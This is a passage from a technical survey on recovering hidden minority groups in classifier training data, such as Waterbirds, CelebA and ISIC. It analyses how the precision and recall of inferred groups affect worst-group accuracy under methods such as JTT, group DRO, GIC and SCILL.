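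The measure of recovery is the capture rate, the share of a true group that the network sends to a given leaf, averaged over five runs. The rates seem to describe test images, so they are not directly comparable with the recall of a set of training images. Two of the five datasets come from the work on GEORGE. The task in Undersampled MNIST is to tell whether a digit is below 5, and the training data contain very few eights. ISIC consists of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and some of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them.

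The last column below is calculated from the capture rates and the training counts. It assumes the worst case, in which every image from the rest of the class that is not in the easy leaf is in the hard leaf.

| Target group | In the hard leaf | Rest of the class in the easy leaf | Target's minimum share of its class in the hard leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 82.2% | 92.3% | 36% |
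| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 74.4% | 89.5% | 27% |
| CelebA: blond men | 73.3% | 74.2% | 15% |
| CelebA: non-blond women | 28.7% | 85.1% | 67% |
| Colored MNIST: digits in another class's colour | 83.7% | 98.7% | 24% |
| Undersampled MNIST: digit 8 | 71.4% | 86.4% | 6% |
| ISIC: benign lesions without a patch | 47.3% | 99.7% | 99% |

The capture rates look good for most of the groups, and they show that images that break the usual pairing tend to end up in the hard leaves. But a hard leaf with a high capture rate can still consist mostly of other images. The eights are the extreme case. The training data contains 234 of them and 18,859 other digits from 5 to 9, so even if only 13.6 percent of the larger group ended up in the hard leaf, they could outnumber the captured eights by 15 to 1.

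In ISIC, Garg and colleagues call benign lesions without a patch a minority subgroup, but they make up more than half of the training images (9,861 of 19,124). A hard leaf with almost no other benign images is therefore less impressive than 99 percent sounds.

On Undersampled MNIST, the first network also makes too few errors on the worst group. It already classifies 80.8 percent of that group correctly, compared with 18.6 percent on Waterbirds, 23.7 percent on CelebA and none on Colored MNIST, so there are fewer misclassified eights to send to the hard leaf. Garg and colleagues give the same explanation and describe the dataset as only mildly biased towards the spurious attribute. Splitting the four leaves into eight didn't help. The reported capture rate was then 44.7 percent for eights and 60.3 percent for blond men.

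### Which majority images get in?

All of these methods look for minority images early in training, or use features from a network that still shows the effects of the spurious attribute. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead starts from a fully trained network that fits nearly all its training images. Kumar reasons that such a network classifies majority images by a shared rule, such as the background, but has to memorise minority images one by one, which makes its predictions for them more fragile. Kumar therefore blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes.

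On Waterbirds, this flags 462 images, of which 169 belong to the minority groups, giving a recall of 70.4 percent and a precision of 36.6 percent. The $F_1$ score is 48 percent, almost the same as the 47 percent for JTT's error set with the same target, but the two sets contain different mistakes. The table shows the share of each group that each method includes. For the tree, the majority figures are upper limits.

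| Group | JTT error set | Flagged after blurring | NCT hard leaves (test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 37.0% | 70.7% | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 69.6% | 74.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 12.9% | 3.5% | up to 10.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1% | 7.3% | up to 7.7% |

JTT mainly adds waterbirds on water, while blurring mainly adds landbirds on land, which make up about 256 of the 293 majority images it flags. Blurring flags only 7.3 percent of landbirds on land, but the group is so large that it supplies more of the flagged images than both minority groups together.

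JTT's recall also differs widely between the two minority groups, as we would expect if a rare label and an unusual background both cause mistakes. Blurring finds about 70 percent of each group, so it seems less sensitive to the label. The tree's capture rates are also fairly even.

Kumar's result is limited evidence until it is repeated, because it comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur. Kumar reports preliminary evidence that the separation is worse earlier in training, but has not tested this systematically. If this holds up, minority images also stand out later in training, contrary to the assumption behind the designs of JTT and SPARE.

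### Which datasets are hard?

Methods recover minority groups best when the spurious attribute is simple and the first network relies on it heavily. Colored MNIST meets both conditions. SPARE forms tight clusters on it, and the tree has an 83.7 percent capture rate. Waterbirds is somewhat harder, and its results depend more on the method. MultiNLI is hard for JTT because the first network makes many mistakes unrelated to negation words.

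How well methods recover minority groups in CelebA depends on the group. JTT finds nearly all blond men, but neither JTT nor the tree finds many non-blond women, who are more than fifty times as numerous. A standard network classifies most of these women correctly, so methods that look for its mistakes miss most of them. Clustering within each hair colour could in principle find them, and the association between SPARE's clusters and gender suggests that it does so to some extent.

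The attribute itself is also more complicated in CelebA. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, test Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which produces a heatmap for each image showing the pixels behind the network's decision, then clusters the heatmaps. Each cluster then receives a group label. This works less well when the attribute is gender, because the evidence for it is spread over beards, hairstyles, chins and make-up, so the heatmaps don't fall into clear clusters. In another version of CelebA, Delzer and Bender use a much simpler attribute, a watermark in one corner of the image.

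They also make the minority groups far smaller than in the usual benchmarks. Most of their training sets have 800 images, with eight in each minority group, and they find that SpRAy struggles with such severe imbalance. At this size, a single wrong assignment changes a group's recall by 12.5 percentage points. The validation sets have two images per minority group, which would leave almost no basis for choosing when to infer groups with JTT and SPARE if they were tuned as in their original benchmark experiments.

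## What do mistakes in the inferred groups do to training?

Mistakes in the inferred groups can affect the final classifier only through the second training run, and the harm depends on how that run uses the groups. JTT counts each image in its inferred set many times, so mistakes change which images dominate the training data. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest average loss, and putting images in the wrong groups changes the groups' average losses.

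### Upweighting an imperfect set

Take a single class, and let $\pi$ be the minority group's share of it. Suppose the inferred set has recall $r$ for that minority group and precision $p$ within the class. As fractions of the class, the set then contains $\pi r$ minority images and $\pi r / p$ images overall. Counting each of them $\lambda$ times is the same as adding $\lambda - 1$ extra copies, so

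$$\text{effective minority share} = \frac{\pi\,\bigl(1 + (\lambda-1)\,r\bigr)}{1 + (\lambda-1)\,\pi r/p}.$$

This is a weighted average of $\pi$, the minority share among the original images, and $p$, the minority share among the extra copies. As $\lambda$ grows, the copies outweigh the originals and the average approaches $p$. The minority's share therefore cannot exceed the precision, $p$, if $p$ is above $\pi$. A random set has $p = \pi$ on average, and when the two are equal, no upweight factor changes the composition of the class.

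Recall determines how many different images carry the extra weight. Suppose the inferred set were a single waterbird on land. Its precision would be 100 percent, and an upweight factor of 1,000 would raise waterbirds on land to half the weight of their class. But one photograph would supply 95 percent of that group's weight, and a network could satisfy it by memorising the photograph. Survey statisticians measure this kind of concentration by the effective sample size,

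$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. For the 56 waterbirds on land it would be 1.1 in this case. With JTT's actual error set and $\lambda = 100$ it is 49.

As in the formula of Garg and colleagues, the ceiling depends on how much more often the first network misclassifies minority images than majority ones. In an example from Sohoni and colleagues, a network classifies two equally large subclasses with 90 and 60 percent accuracy, so the second subclass accounts for 80 percent of the mistakes. If it made up only 5 percent of the class, it would account for 17 percent of the mistakes at the same accuracies. On Waterbirds, the minority's error rate is about 7 times the majority's among waterbirds and over 300 times among landbirds, which is why precision is 26.5 percent for waterbirds and 94.4 percent for landbirds.

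### The Waterbirds error set at an upweight factor of 100

Liu and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 100$ for Waterbirds, with a first network trained for 60 passes through the data. Applying that factor to the reconstructed error set gives these weights:

| Group | Training images | Weight at λ = 100 | Share of class before | Share of class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 4,907 | 5.0% | 25.3% |
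| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 14,521 | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6,916 | 5.0% | 64.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,894 | 95.0% | 36.0% |

Waterbirds on land stay close to their ceiling of 26.5 percent, about half their share in a balanced class. Even so, the link between background and label nearly disappears. The share of waterbirds falls from 85 to 68 percent among images with water and rises from under 2 to 56 percent among images with land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 percent of the original training data but on 61 percent of the reweighted data, less than the 64 percent it could get by always predicting "waterbird".

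So an error set with a worst-group precision of 19 percent can remove most of the spurious correlation, partly because a classifier learns from both classes at once. The background carries no information about the label when water is equally common behind waterbirds and landbirds, which happens when the two minority shares in the table add up to 100 percent. They add up to 10 percent before reweighting and 89 percent after, when the surplus of landbirds on water makes up for the shortage of waterbirds on land.

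The upweight factor can also compensate for an imprecise set:

| Upweight factor | Waterbirds on land, share of class | Landbirds on water, share of class | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 85.2% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 21.3% | 29.2% | 71.2% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 24.1% | 48.8% | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| 100 | 25.3% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
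| 176 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| No limit | 26.5% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 92.5% |

At an upweight factor of about 176, the background would be uninformative, and above that, a land background would predict waterbirds. With a set containing exactly the two minority groups, the background would become uninformative at a factor of 19. At a factor of 100, that set would put 84 percent of each class on its unusual background and reverse the correlation. A more accurate set with the wrong factor can therefore leave a stronger spurious correlation than a less accurate set with a suitable one. Liu and colleagues chose the factor by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, so they could adapt it to the error set.

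The ceiling matters more on CelebA, where the factor was 50. Reweighting can raise men's share of blond images from 5.7 percent to at most just under 11 percent, their share of the blond images in the error set. It changes the balance between the classes more, raising blond images from 15 to about 72 percent of the total weight.

The error set for CivilComments is close to a random set. It includes nearly all toxic comments, whatever the identity, so precision within the toxic class is almost equal to the base rate. Upweighting the error set by a factor of 6 increases the weight of every toxic group by a factor of about 5.8, while the mix of identities among toxic comments stays the same.

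These figures describe the second network's training data, but they don't determine what the network learns. In large networks, the effect of weighting the examples can fade during training.

### Averaging the losses of mixed groups

Group DRO uses the groups differently. It needs each group's average loss, and an inferred group mixes examples from several true groups. Suppose that the mistakes are independent of the loss, so that the examples a true group contributes are a random sample of it. Write $a_{kg}$ for the share of inferred group $k$ that comes from true group $g$. The expected loss of the inferred group is then

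$$\hat{L}_k = \sum_g a_{kg} L_g .$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the loss of the worst inferred group is at most that of the worst true group, and usually lower.

For a numerical example, take a class with one minority and one majority group. The method infers two groups, one with 25 percent minority images and the other with 1 percent. Compare two classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
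|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true minority | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss on the true majority | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss on inferred group 1 (25% minority) | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Loss on inferred group 2 (1% minority) | 0.119 | 0.505 |

With the true groups, group DRO selects B, whose worst loss is 1.0, over A, whose worst loss is 2.0. With the inferred groups it selects A, although A's minority loss is twice B's. At a precision of 25 percent, reducing the minority loss by 1.0 offsets an increase of only a third as much in the majority loss. B's minority loss is 1.0 lower than A's, but its majority loss is 0.4 higher, slightly more than that reduction can offset.

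The mixing matters less when a network can do well on every group. Losses are never negative, so under the same assumption a true group's loss is at most $\hat{L}_k / a_{kg}$. With 25 percent precision, this bound is four times the inferred group's loss. If group DRO brings the inferred group's loss close to zero, the minority's training loss must also be close to zero.

Experiments with mistakes added at random fit this account. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) used census records with three racial groups and credit records with three levels of education. They moved 10 to 50 percent of the people to a different group at random, then trained classifiers under fairness constraints, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group. The classifiers met the constraints on the noisy groups, but violations on the true groups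 grew as the noise increased.

Random relabelling is especially damaging for small groups. Suppose one of three groups has 5 percent of the data, and 10 percent of all people switch to one of the other two groups with equal probability. The small group keeps 90 percent of its members, but it gains so many from the larger groups that it nearly doubles in size and its precision falls to 49 percent.

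### Why error sets don't fit the averaging formula

JTT's error set breaks the independence assumption because membership depends on the first network's loss. That network's error rate on the waterbirds in the set is 100 percent by construction. Under the independence assumption it would be 33 percent, the average of the error rates for waterbirds on land (87.5 percent) and waterbirds on water (12.9 percent), weighted by their shares of the set. The error rate of the worst inferred group is therefore higher here than that of the true worst group, waterbirds on land.

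An ambiguous or mislabelled photograph will probably be difficult for a second network too, although the two networks won't make exactly the same mistakes. If group DRO trained on error-set groups, it could therefore give extra weight to majority images that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the background.

Clustering can go in either direction. Sohoni and colleagues compared the accuracy of a standard network on GEORGE's worst cluster with its accuracy on the worst annotated group:

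| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst annotated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Undersampled MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst cluster looks better than the worst true group, as expected from averaging. On Undersampled MNIST it looks worse, but the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. On the skin lesions of ISIC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one was 0.893 for the worst cluster and 0.922 for the annotated group, lesions without a coloured patch.

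The ISIC clusters seem to separate out lesions that are harder to classify than the average lesion without a patch. In 70 percent of the runs, one cluster consisted mainly of lesions that doctors needed a biopsy to diagnose, and the network scored 0.875 on such lesions. GEORGE can also cluster images by their distance from the decision boundary, which makes its groups depend on the loss for much the same reason as JTT's.

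### What the bounds guarantee

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the total variation distance between a noisy group and the true one is at most $\gamma$, a classifier that satisfies a constraint on the noisy group violates it on the true group by at most $\gamma$. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound holds for any criterion on which two examples can differ by at most 1, so it covers error rates. For example, a classifier with a 10 percent error rate on the noisy group has an error rate of at most $10 + 100\gamma$ percent on the true group.

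The distance is hard to measure directly. Wang and colleagues show that when the noisy and true groups have the same size, the distance is at most the share of the true group that the noisy labels miss, or one minus the recall. With 90 percent recall, the error rate on the true group could be at most 10 points higher than on the noisy group.

JTT's error set doesn't qualify, because it is more than four times the size of the worst group. For sets of unequal size, the corresponding limit is one minus the smaller of precision and recall, here 81 percent. If the final network made 10 percent errors on the error set, the theorem would allow up to 91 percent errors on waterbirds on land. Counting images gives a tighter bound. Ten percent of the set's 257 images is 25 mistakes. If all 25 were waterbirds on land, and the network also misclassified the seven waterbirds on land that the set misses,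 the group's error rate would be 57 percent. Both bounds guarantee almost nothing, even though the set removes most of the spurious correlation, because they have to allow for the worst possible arrangement of the mistakes.

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to restore the guarantee. The first enforces the constraint on every distribution within distance $\gamma$ of the noisy group. The second uses a small dataset with both noisy and true group labels to estimate how often each noisy label corresponds to each true group. Both met the true constraints on average at every noise level, but had higher overall error rates than using the noisy groups alone.

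GEORGE's theory avoids assigning each image to one group. Suppose we knew the distribution of features in each subclass. An image with features $x$ would then count towards the loss of subclass $c$ with weight

$$w(x,c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \text{class of } c)},$$

which equals the probability that the image belongs to $c$ divided by $c$'s share of the class. If $c$ is 5 percent of its class and an image has a 30 percent chance of belonging to it, the weight is 6. Sohoni and colleagues prove that the weighted average loss over the class is an unbiased estimate of the subclass loss, and that the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

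Estimating the group losses well therefore doesn't require recovering the groups accurately. For example, if two equally common subclasses follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, even the best possible assignment puts 16 percent of the images in the wrong subclass. The weighted averages still converge to the correct losses.

In practice the distributions have to be estimated as well. If each estimate lies within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the truth and no loss exceeds $M$, the additional error in a group's loss is at most

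$$\frac{3M\epsilon}{\hat{\pi}_{\min}},$$

plus a term that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$. Here $\hat{\pi}_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the smallest subclass. On Waterbirds that share is 1.2 percent, so the bound is below $M$, and therefore informative, only if $\epsilon$ is under 0.4 percent. A tighter step in the proof uses the group's share of its own class, 5 percent, and that version requires $\epsilon$ to be under 2.4 percent. Both are demanding for photographs, and Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy is difficult to ensure.

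They show that it is achievable in one special case, when each subclass has its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space that the method can access. With enough data, the worst-subclass loss then approaches the best achievable value at the same rate as it would with true labels, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers GEORGE with probabilistic assignments, but the benchmark version assigns each image to a single cluster. The theorem also assumes that the right features are available, but finding them is a large part of the problem.

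### Useful groups need not match the annotated ones

EIIL can also pass its groups to invariant learning, which penalises a classifier when its features relate to the label differently in different groups. One such penalty is the variance of the loss across groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that the groups must meet for invariant learning to work. Neither is stated in terms of overlap with annotated groups.

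The first condition, falsity exposure, concerns whether the groups reveal every spurious correlation. Let $h$ be any function of the spurious features. If $h$ predicts the label equally well in every group, it must carry no information about the label overall:

$$P(Y \mid h, g) = P(Y \mid h, g') \text{ for all } g, g' \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(Y \mid h) = P(Y).$$

Otherwise the classifier can keep using $h$ without penalty. The second condition, label balance, requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. Chen and colleagues prove that when the proportions differ, a classifier that meets the invariance constraint must depend on the spurious features.

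On Waterbirds, a split into majority and minority images meets both conditions, since waterbirds are 23 percent of each part. JTT's error set would fail the second condition, because waterbirds are 72 percent of the images inside it and 20 percent of those outside. JTT isn't an invariant learning method, so this would matter only if someone used its error set for invariant learning.

Even a perfect split into majority and minority can fail when there are two spurious attributes. Chen and colleagues prove this for two binary attributes that are independent of each other within each class. The split follows the attribute more strongly linked to the label, so the other attribute predicts the label equally well in both parts and the classifier keeps using it.

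Their own method, SCILL, starts from a reference model that predicts the label from spurious features. SCILL puts images with similar predictions into sets, and keeps splitting the sets until the predictions within each one no longer distinguish the labels. It then reweights the images so that every set has the same label proportions. On Waterbirds, an ideal reference model would produce one set for water and one for land. Reweighting would make waterbirds 23 percent of each set, which removes the correlation between bird type and background, but the two sets match neither the four annotated groups nor the majority and minority parts.

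Chen and colleagues tested the two-attribute case on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a misleading patch. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the best possible classifier that ignores both attributes scores about 75 percent. The results below use the same invariance penalty for every grouping, with settings chosen on data from the test distribution.

| Groups used in training | Test accuracy |
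|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 54.5% |
| Majority and minority, inferred by EIIL | 63.6% |
| Majority and minority, true split | 63.9% |
| SCILL's sets, learned reference model | 67.5% |
| SCILL's sets, true spurious attributes | 70.2% |

Replacing the groups EIIL inferred with the true groups gained only 0.3 points, while a different kind of grouping gained almost four points even with an imperfect reference model. Label balance also mattered, since accuracy fell to 59.4 percent (last row) when Chen and colleagues deliberately distorted the label weights.

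The same pattern appeared, with smaller differences, for networks trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words no longer indicate entailment. EIIL's two groups had very different label proportions, with a ratio between the same two labels of 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Correcting the proportions didn't help, as accuracy was 66.4 percent before and 63.9 percent after, but SCILL reached 68.7 percent. Standard training got 64.9 percent and varied by about three points between runs, so only SCILL's advantage over it is reasonably clear.

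The proofs assume that the genuine and spurious features are independent within each class. The guarantee for SCILL also requires a reference model that uses only spurious features, so someone has to know enough about the spurious correlation to build one.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that group inference for invariant learning requires such knowledge. For example, suppose every training image has two attributes, a shape and a background, and each agrees with the label in 90 percent of images, independently of the other within each class. In one world, the shape still agrees with the label in 90 percent of test images, but the background agrees in only 10 percent. In another, the reverse is true. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any method infers the same groups and produces the same classifier. A classifier that follows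 the shape scores 90 percent in the first world and 10 percent in the second.

Each method therefore needs information from outside the labelled training images, such as GIC's comparison data or the labels on a validation set. JTT, EIIL and SPARE also depend on which features a network learns first. If a network learned the shape of the bird before the background, it would misclassify birds with unusual shapes. Within each class, these birds would be no more likely than others to have an unusual background, so $p$ would equal $\pi$ and upweighting them would leave the backgrounds as unbalanced as before.

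## Does better recovery go with higher worst-group accuracy?

Better recovery generally goes with higher worst-group accuracy, but the relationship is loose. When researchers vary only the quality of the inferred groups and keep the rest of training the same, worst-group accuracy usually moves in the same direction. The relationship is harder to see across datasets or between complete methods, because the baseline, the second training stage and the settings can each change accuracy as much as the groups do.

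### JTT on four datasets

Liu and colleagues measured JTT's worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks, alongside standard training, group DRO with the true groups, and two other methods that need no group labels for the training set. The last column below is the share of the gap between standard training and group DRO that JTT closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{JTT} - \text{ERM}}{\text{group DRO} - \text{ERM}}.$$

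| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

The mean of the last column is 75 percent. JTT pays for this with an average accuracy 4.2 points below that of standard training.

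Ranking the four datasets by gap closed gives the same order as ranking them by the error set's recall of the worst group, which falls from 96.9 percent on CivilComments to 67.1 percent on MultiNLI. Ranking them by precision gives a different order, with Waterbirds first and CivilComments third. This is weak evidence that recall matters more than precision, because two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24.

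The CivilComments data point is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels there gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. JTT's error set consists almost entirely of toxic comments, so upweighting it is nearly the same as balancing the labels, and could close 95 percent of the gap without using the identities. Without CivilComments, three data points remain, and the chance of a complete match rises to one in six.

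The gap closed also depends heavily on the baseline. For *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) retrained the same methods with their own hyperparameter search. On CelebA, their JTT scored 81.5 percent, almost the same as the original, but their ERM scored 78.7 percent instead of 47.2. With their numbers, JTT closes 54 percent of the gap on Waterbirds and 26 percent on CelebA, which reverses the original order of the two datasets. MultiNLI is the most convincing case in the original table because it comes last on recall, precision and gap closed.

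Comparing two methods on one dataset avoids the problem of different baselines. On CelebA, CVaR DRO concentrates on the 0.852 percent of training images with the highest loss. That is 1,387 images, the same as the number of blond men, so the set's precision and recall are equal. Liu and colleagues put the recall at 13 percent. CVaR DRO's set is therefore slightly more precise than JTT's (13 percent versus 9.4 percent), but it contains far fewer of the blond men (13 percent versus nearly 95 percent). CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy is 17 points lower than JTT's.

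This again favours recall, but CVaR DRO also differs from JTT in choosing a new set at every step. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set on Waterbirds after every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 77.1 percent, close to CVaR DRO's 75.9. With 50 passes between updates, it was 88.6 percent. Some of CVaR DRO's disadvantage may therefore come from changing its set so often rather than from the set's low recall.

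### GIC and more precise groups

Han and Zou argue that more precise groups raise worst-group accuracy. Their method, GIC, predicts the spurious attribute using a comparison dataset. For Waterbirds, this is the validation set, where half the birds of each type are on water.

Write $\hat a$ for the predicted attribute. GIC trains a single-layer classifier on a network's features to minimise

$$H(y, \hat a) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid \hat a)\right).$$

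The first term is the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted attribute, which is small when the attribute predicts the label well. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here it measures how much the relationship between attribute and label changes from one dataset to the other, and it is zero if the relationship stays the same. The weight of the second term, $\gamma$, is 10 for Waterbirds.

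The cross-entropy term alone would favour predicting the bird type, which matches the label perfectly and so has a cross-entropy of 0. Its KL divergence is also 0, because bird type determines the label in both datasets. Waterbirds appear in 85 percent of the training images with water, but in only about 23 percent of the comparison images with water, which is the overall share of waterbirds. If the class proportions are the same in both datasets, the background has a cross-entropy of 0.17 and a KL divergence of 0.37. The whole objective is then −3.6 for background and 0 for bird type, so GIC should learn the background.

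This calculation needs labels for the comparison images. When there are none, GIC replaces $y$ in the second term with the image features. Han and Zou prove that the new term is a lower bound for the old one, but the proof assumes that each inferred group contains the same kind of images in both datasets. This assumption holds if GIC predicts the background but not if it predicts the bird type, because 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water in the training data and only 50 percent in the comparison data. If the features show both properties perfectly, the new term is 0.37 for background and 0.49 for bird type, so it no longer favors the background. We therefore expect the version without labels to be less reliable.

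Han and Zou compare the minority groups inferred by GIC with those from a standard network and from EIIL's inference step. They report higher precision for GIC on almost all of their four datasets. Its recall is above 60 percent on all four, and above 80 percent on Colored MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. They don't specify whether the comparison data behind these GIC results had labels.

They then pass each method's groups to the same four second stages: group DRO, subsampling, upsampling and Mixup. Subsampling discards images from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, and upsampling repeats images from the inferred minority. Mixup blends pairs of images that share a label but differ in the inferred attribute, or that share the inferred attribute but differ in label. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

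| Second stage | Dataset | Standard network | EIIL's inference | GIC, labelled comparison data | GIC, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Waterbirds | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Group DRO | CelebA | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
| Subsampling | Waterbirds | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | CelebA | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 83.1% |
| Upsampling | Waterbirds | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
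| Upsampling | CelebA | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Mixup | Waterbirds | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Mixup | CelebA | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.5% |

With labelled comparison data, GIC gives higher worst-group accuracy than both alternatives in all eight rows, by an average of 5.0 points over the standard network and 2.3 points over EIIL's inference. Each row uses the same second stage throughout, so this is better evidence than a comparison of complete methods.

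The version without labels leads less consistently. It falls behind EIIL's inference in two rows, and on Waterbirds with upsampling it scores 82.1 percent against 83.8 percent for the standard network. Han and Zou list the same 83.8 percent for JTT, so plain error sets did better here than GIC's groups. If the published precision and recall describe this version, more accurate groups led to lower accuracy. If they describe the labelled version, more accurate groups did score higher in the same row, but only by 0.3 points, while JTT's result varies by 1.2 points between runs.

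The training method used in the second stage also has a large effect. On Waterbirds, the labelled version's groups give a worst-group accuracy of 80.2 percent with group DRO and 86.3 percent with Mixup, a bigger difference than the inference method makes in any Waterbirds row. The stopping point matters about as much. Han and Zou stop the second stage where worst-group accuracy is highest on a validation set with group labels. Without this stopping rule, the same groups give 77.7 percent instead of 84.1 with upsampling on Waterbirds, and 80.1 instead of 86.3 with Mixup.

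Some of the remaining shortfall seems to come from the inferred groups. In the same study, Group DRO with the true groups reaches 89.9 percent on Waterbirds and 87.2 percent on CelebA, about 10 and 5 points higher than with GIC's groups. With Mixup, the true groups give 89.2 percent on Waterbirds and 89.3 percent on CelebA. GIC's groups give a result 3 points lower on Waterbirds and equal on CelebA.

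Changing GIC's comparison set can also change the quality of the groups within one method. On Colored MNIST, Han and Zou found that comparison sets of 10 to 1,000 labelled images led to worse predictions of colour and lower worst-group accuracy than unlabelled sets of 3,000 to 10,000. On CelebA, they built four comparison sets. The first had the same group proportions as the training data, and the last, according to their conference slides, had 2,874 images from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose as the proportions moved further from the training data's. Even the first set gave better results than standard training, although they varied more between runs.

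### Flipping known group labels

The most direct test is to corrupt a known fraction of the true group labels and retrain. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* for last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer of a trained network. They flip each example's spurious-attribute label with probability $p$ and leave the class labels correct. They then balance the noisy groups during training, either by upweighting the small ones or by discarding examples from the large ones. With unlimited data, both methods produce the same classifier.

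Suppose the two classes are equally common, and write $\pi$ for the minority group's share of its class. After the flips, the group with the minority label contains a fraction $(1-p)\pi$ of the class that belongs there and a fraction $p(1-\pi)$ that does not. Its recall is $1-p$, and its precision is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{(1-p)\,\pi + p\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Balancing gives each noisy group half of the class's weight. The noisy majority group contains hardly any minority images at first, so true minority images get a share of the class's weight equal to roughly half the precision of the noisy minority group.

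Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy then equals that of ordinary training on data with this minority share. The proof assumes a squared loss and four groups whose features have the same symmetric spread and whose centres form a parallelogram. It also assumes that the direction separating the classes is uncorrelated with the direction separating the attribute values. The table below applies the theorem to the paper's two-dimensional example, where the minority makes up 4 percent of each class. The values are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

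| Labels flipped | Recall | Precision within class | Minority share of class after balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 44% | 22.2% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 27% | 13.9% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 14% | 7.7% | 85% |
| 30% | 70% | 9% | 5.3% | 68% |
| 40% | 60% | 6% | 4.3% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 4.0% | 46% |

Worst-group accuracy falls at every step. It ends at the level of standard training because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. Stromberg and colleagues also saw the same decline in a simulation of 10,000 examples.

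Accuracy falls unevenly, though. The first 10 percent of flips cut the minority's share from 50 to 14 percent but lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The next 20 percent cut the share from 14 to 5 percent and lowered accuracy by 27 points. So two sets of groups can differ a lot in precision and give almost the same accuracy, but when precision is already low, a small further drop can lower accuracy sharply. The precision at which accuracy starts to fall steeply depends on how far apart the groups are in the features, so the same precision could be enough on one dataset and too low on another.

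Recall predicts worst-group accuracy poorly in this experiment. It is still 70 percent when worst-group accuracy has fallen by 31 points, and it is 50 percent when the labels are random. JTT's results are consistent with this, because JTT's upweight factor can partly make up for low precision.

On Waterbirds, flipping 5 percent of the attribute labels would lower precision to 50 percent. Human annotators could easily make that many mistakes. Stromberg and colleagues cite work in which up to 40 percent of people's class labels for images were wrong, and they suspect that labels for spurious attributes have similar error rates.

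Stromberg and colleagues' own method, RAD (Regularized Annotation of Domains), needs no group labels. It fits a linear layer with a strong penalty that leaves only a few features in use, which it assumes are the spurious ones. It then treats the examples this layer misclassifies as the minority and upweights them when it fits the final layer. According to Stromberg and colleagues, RAD is only slightly less accurate than methods that use correct group labels, and it outperforms those methods on several public datasets once 5 percent of the labels are wrong. Imperfect inferred groups can therefore be more useful than true group labels that contain a few errors.

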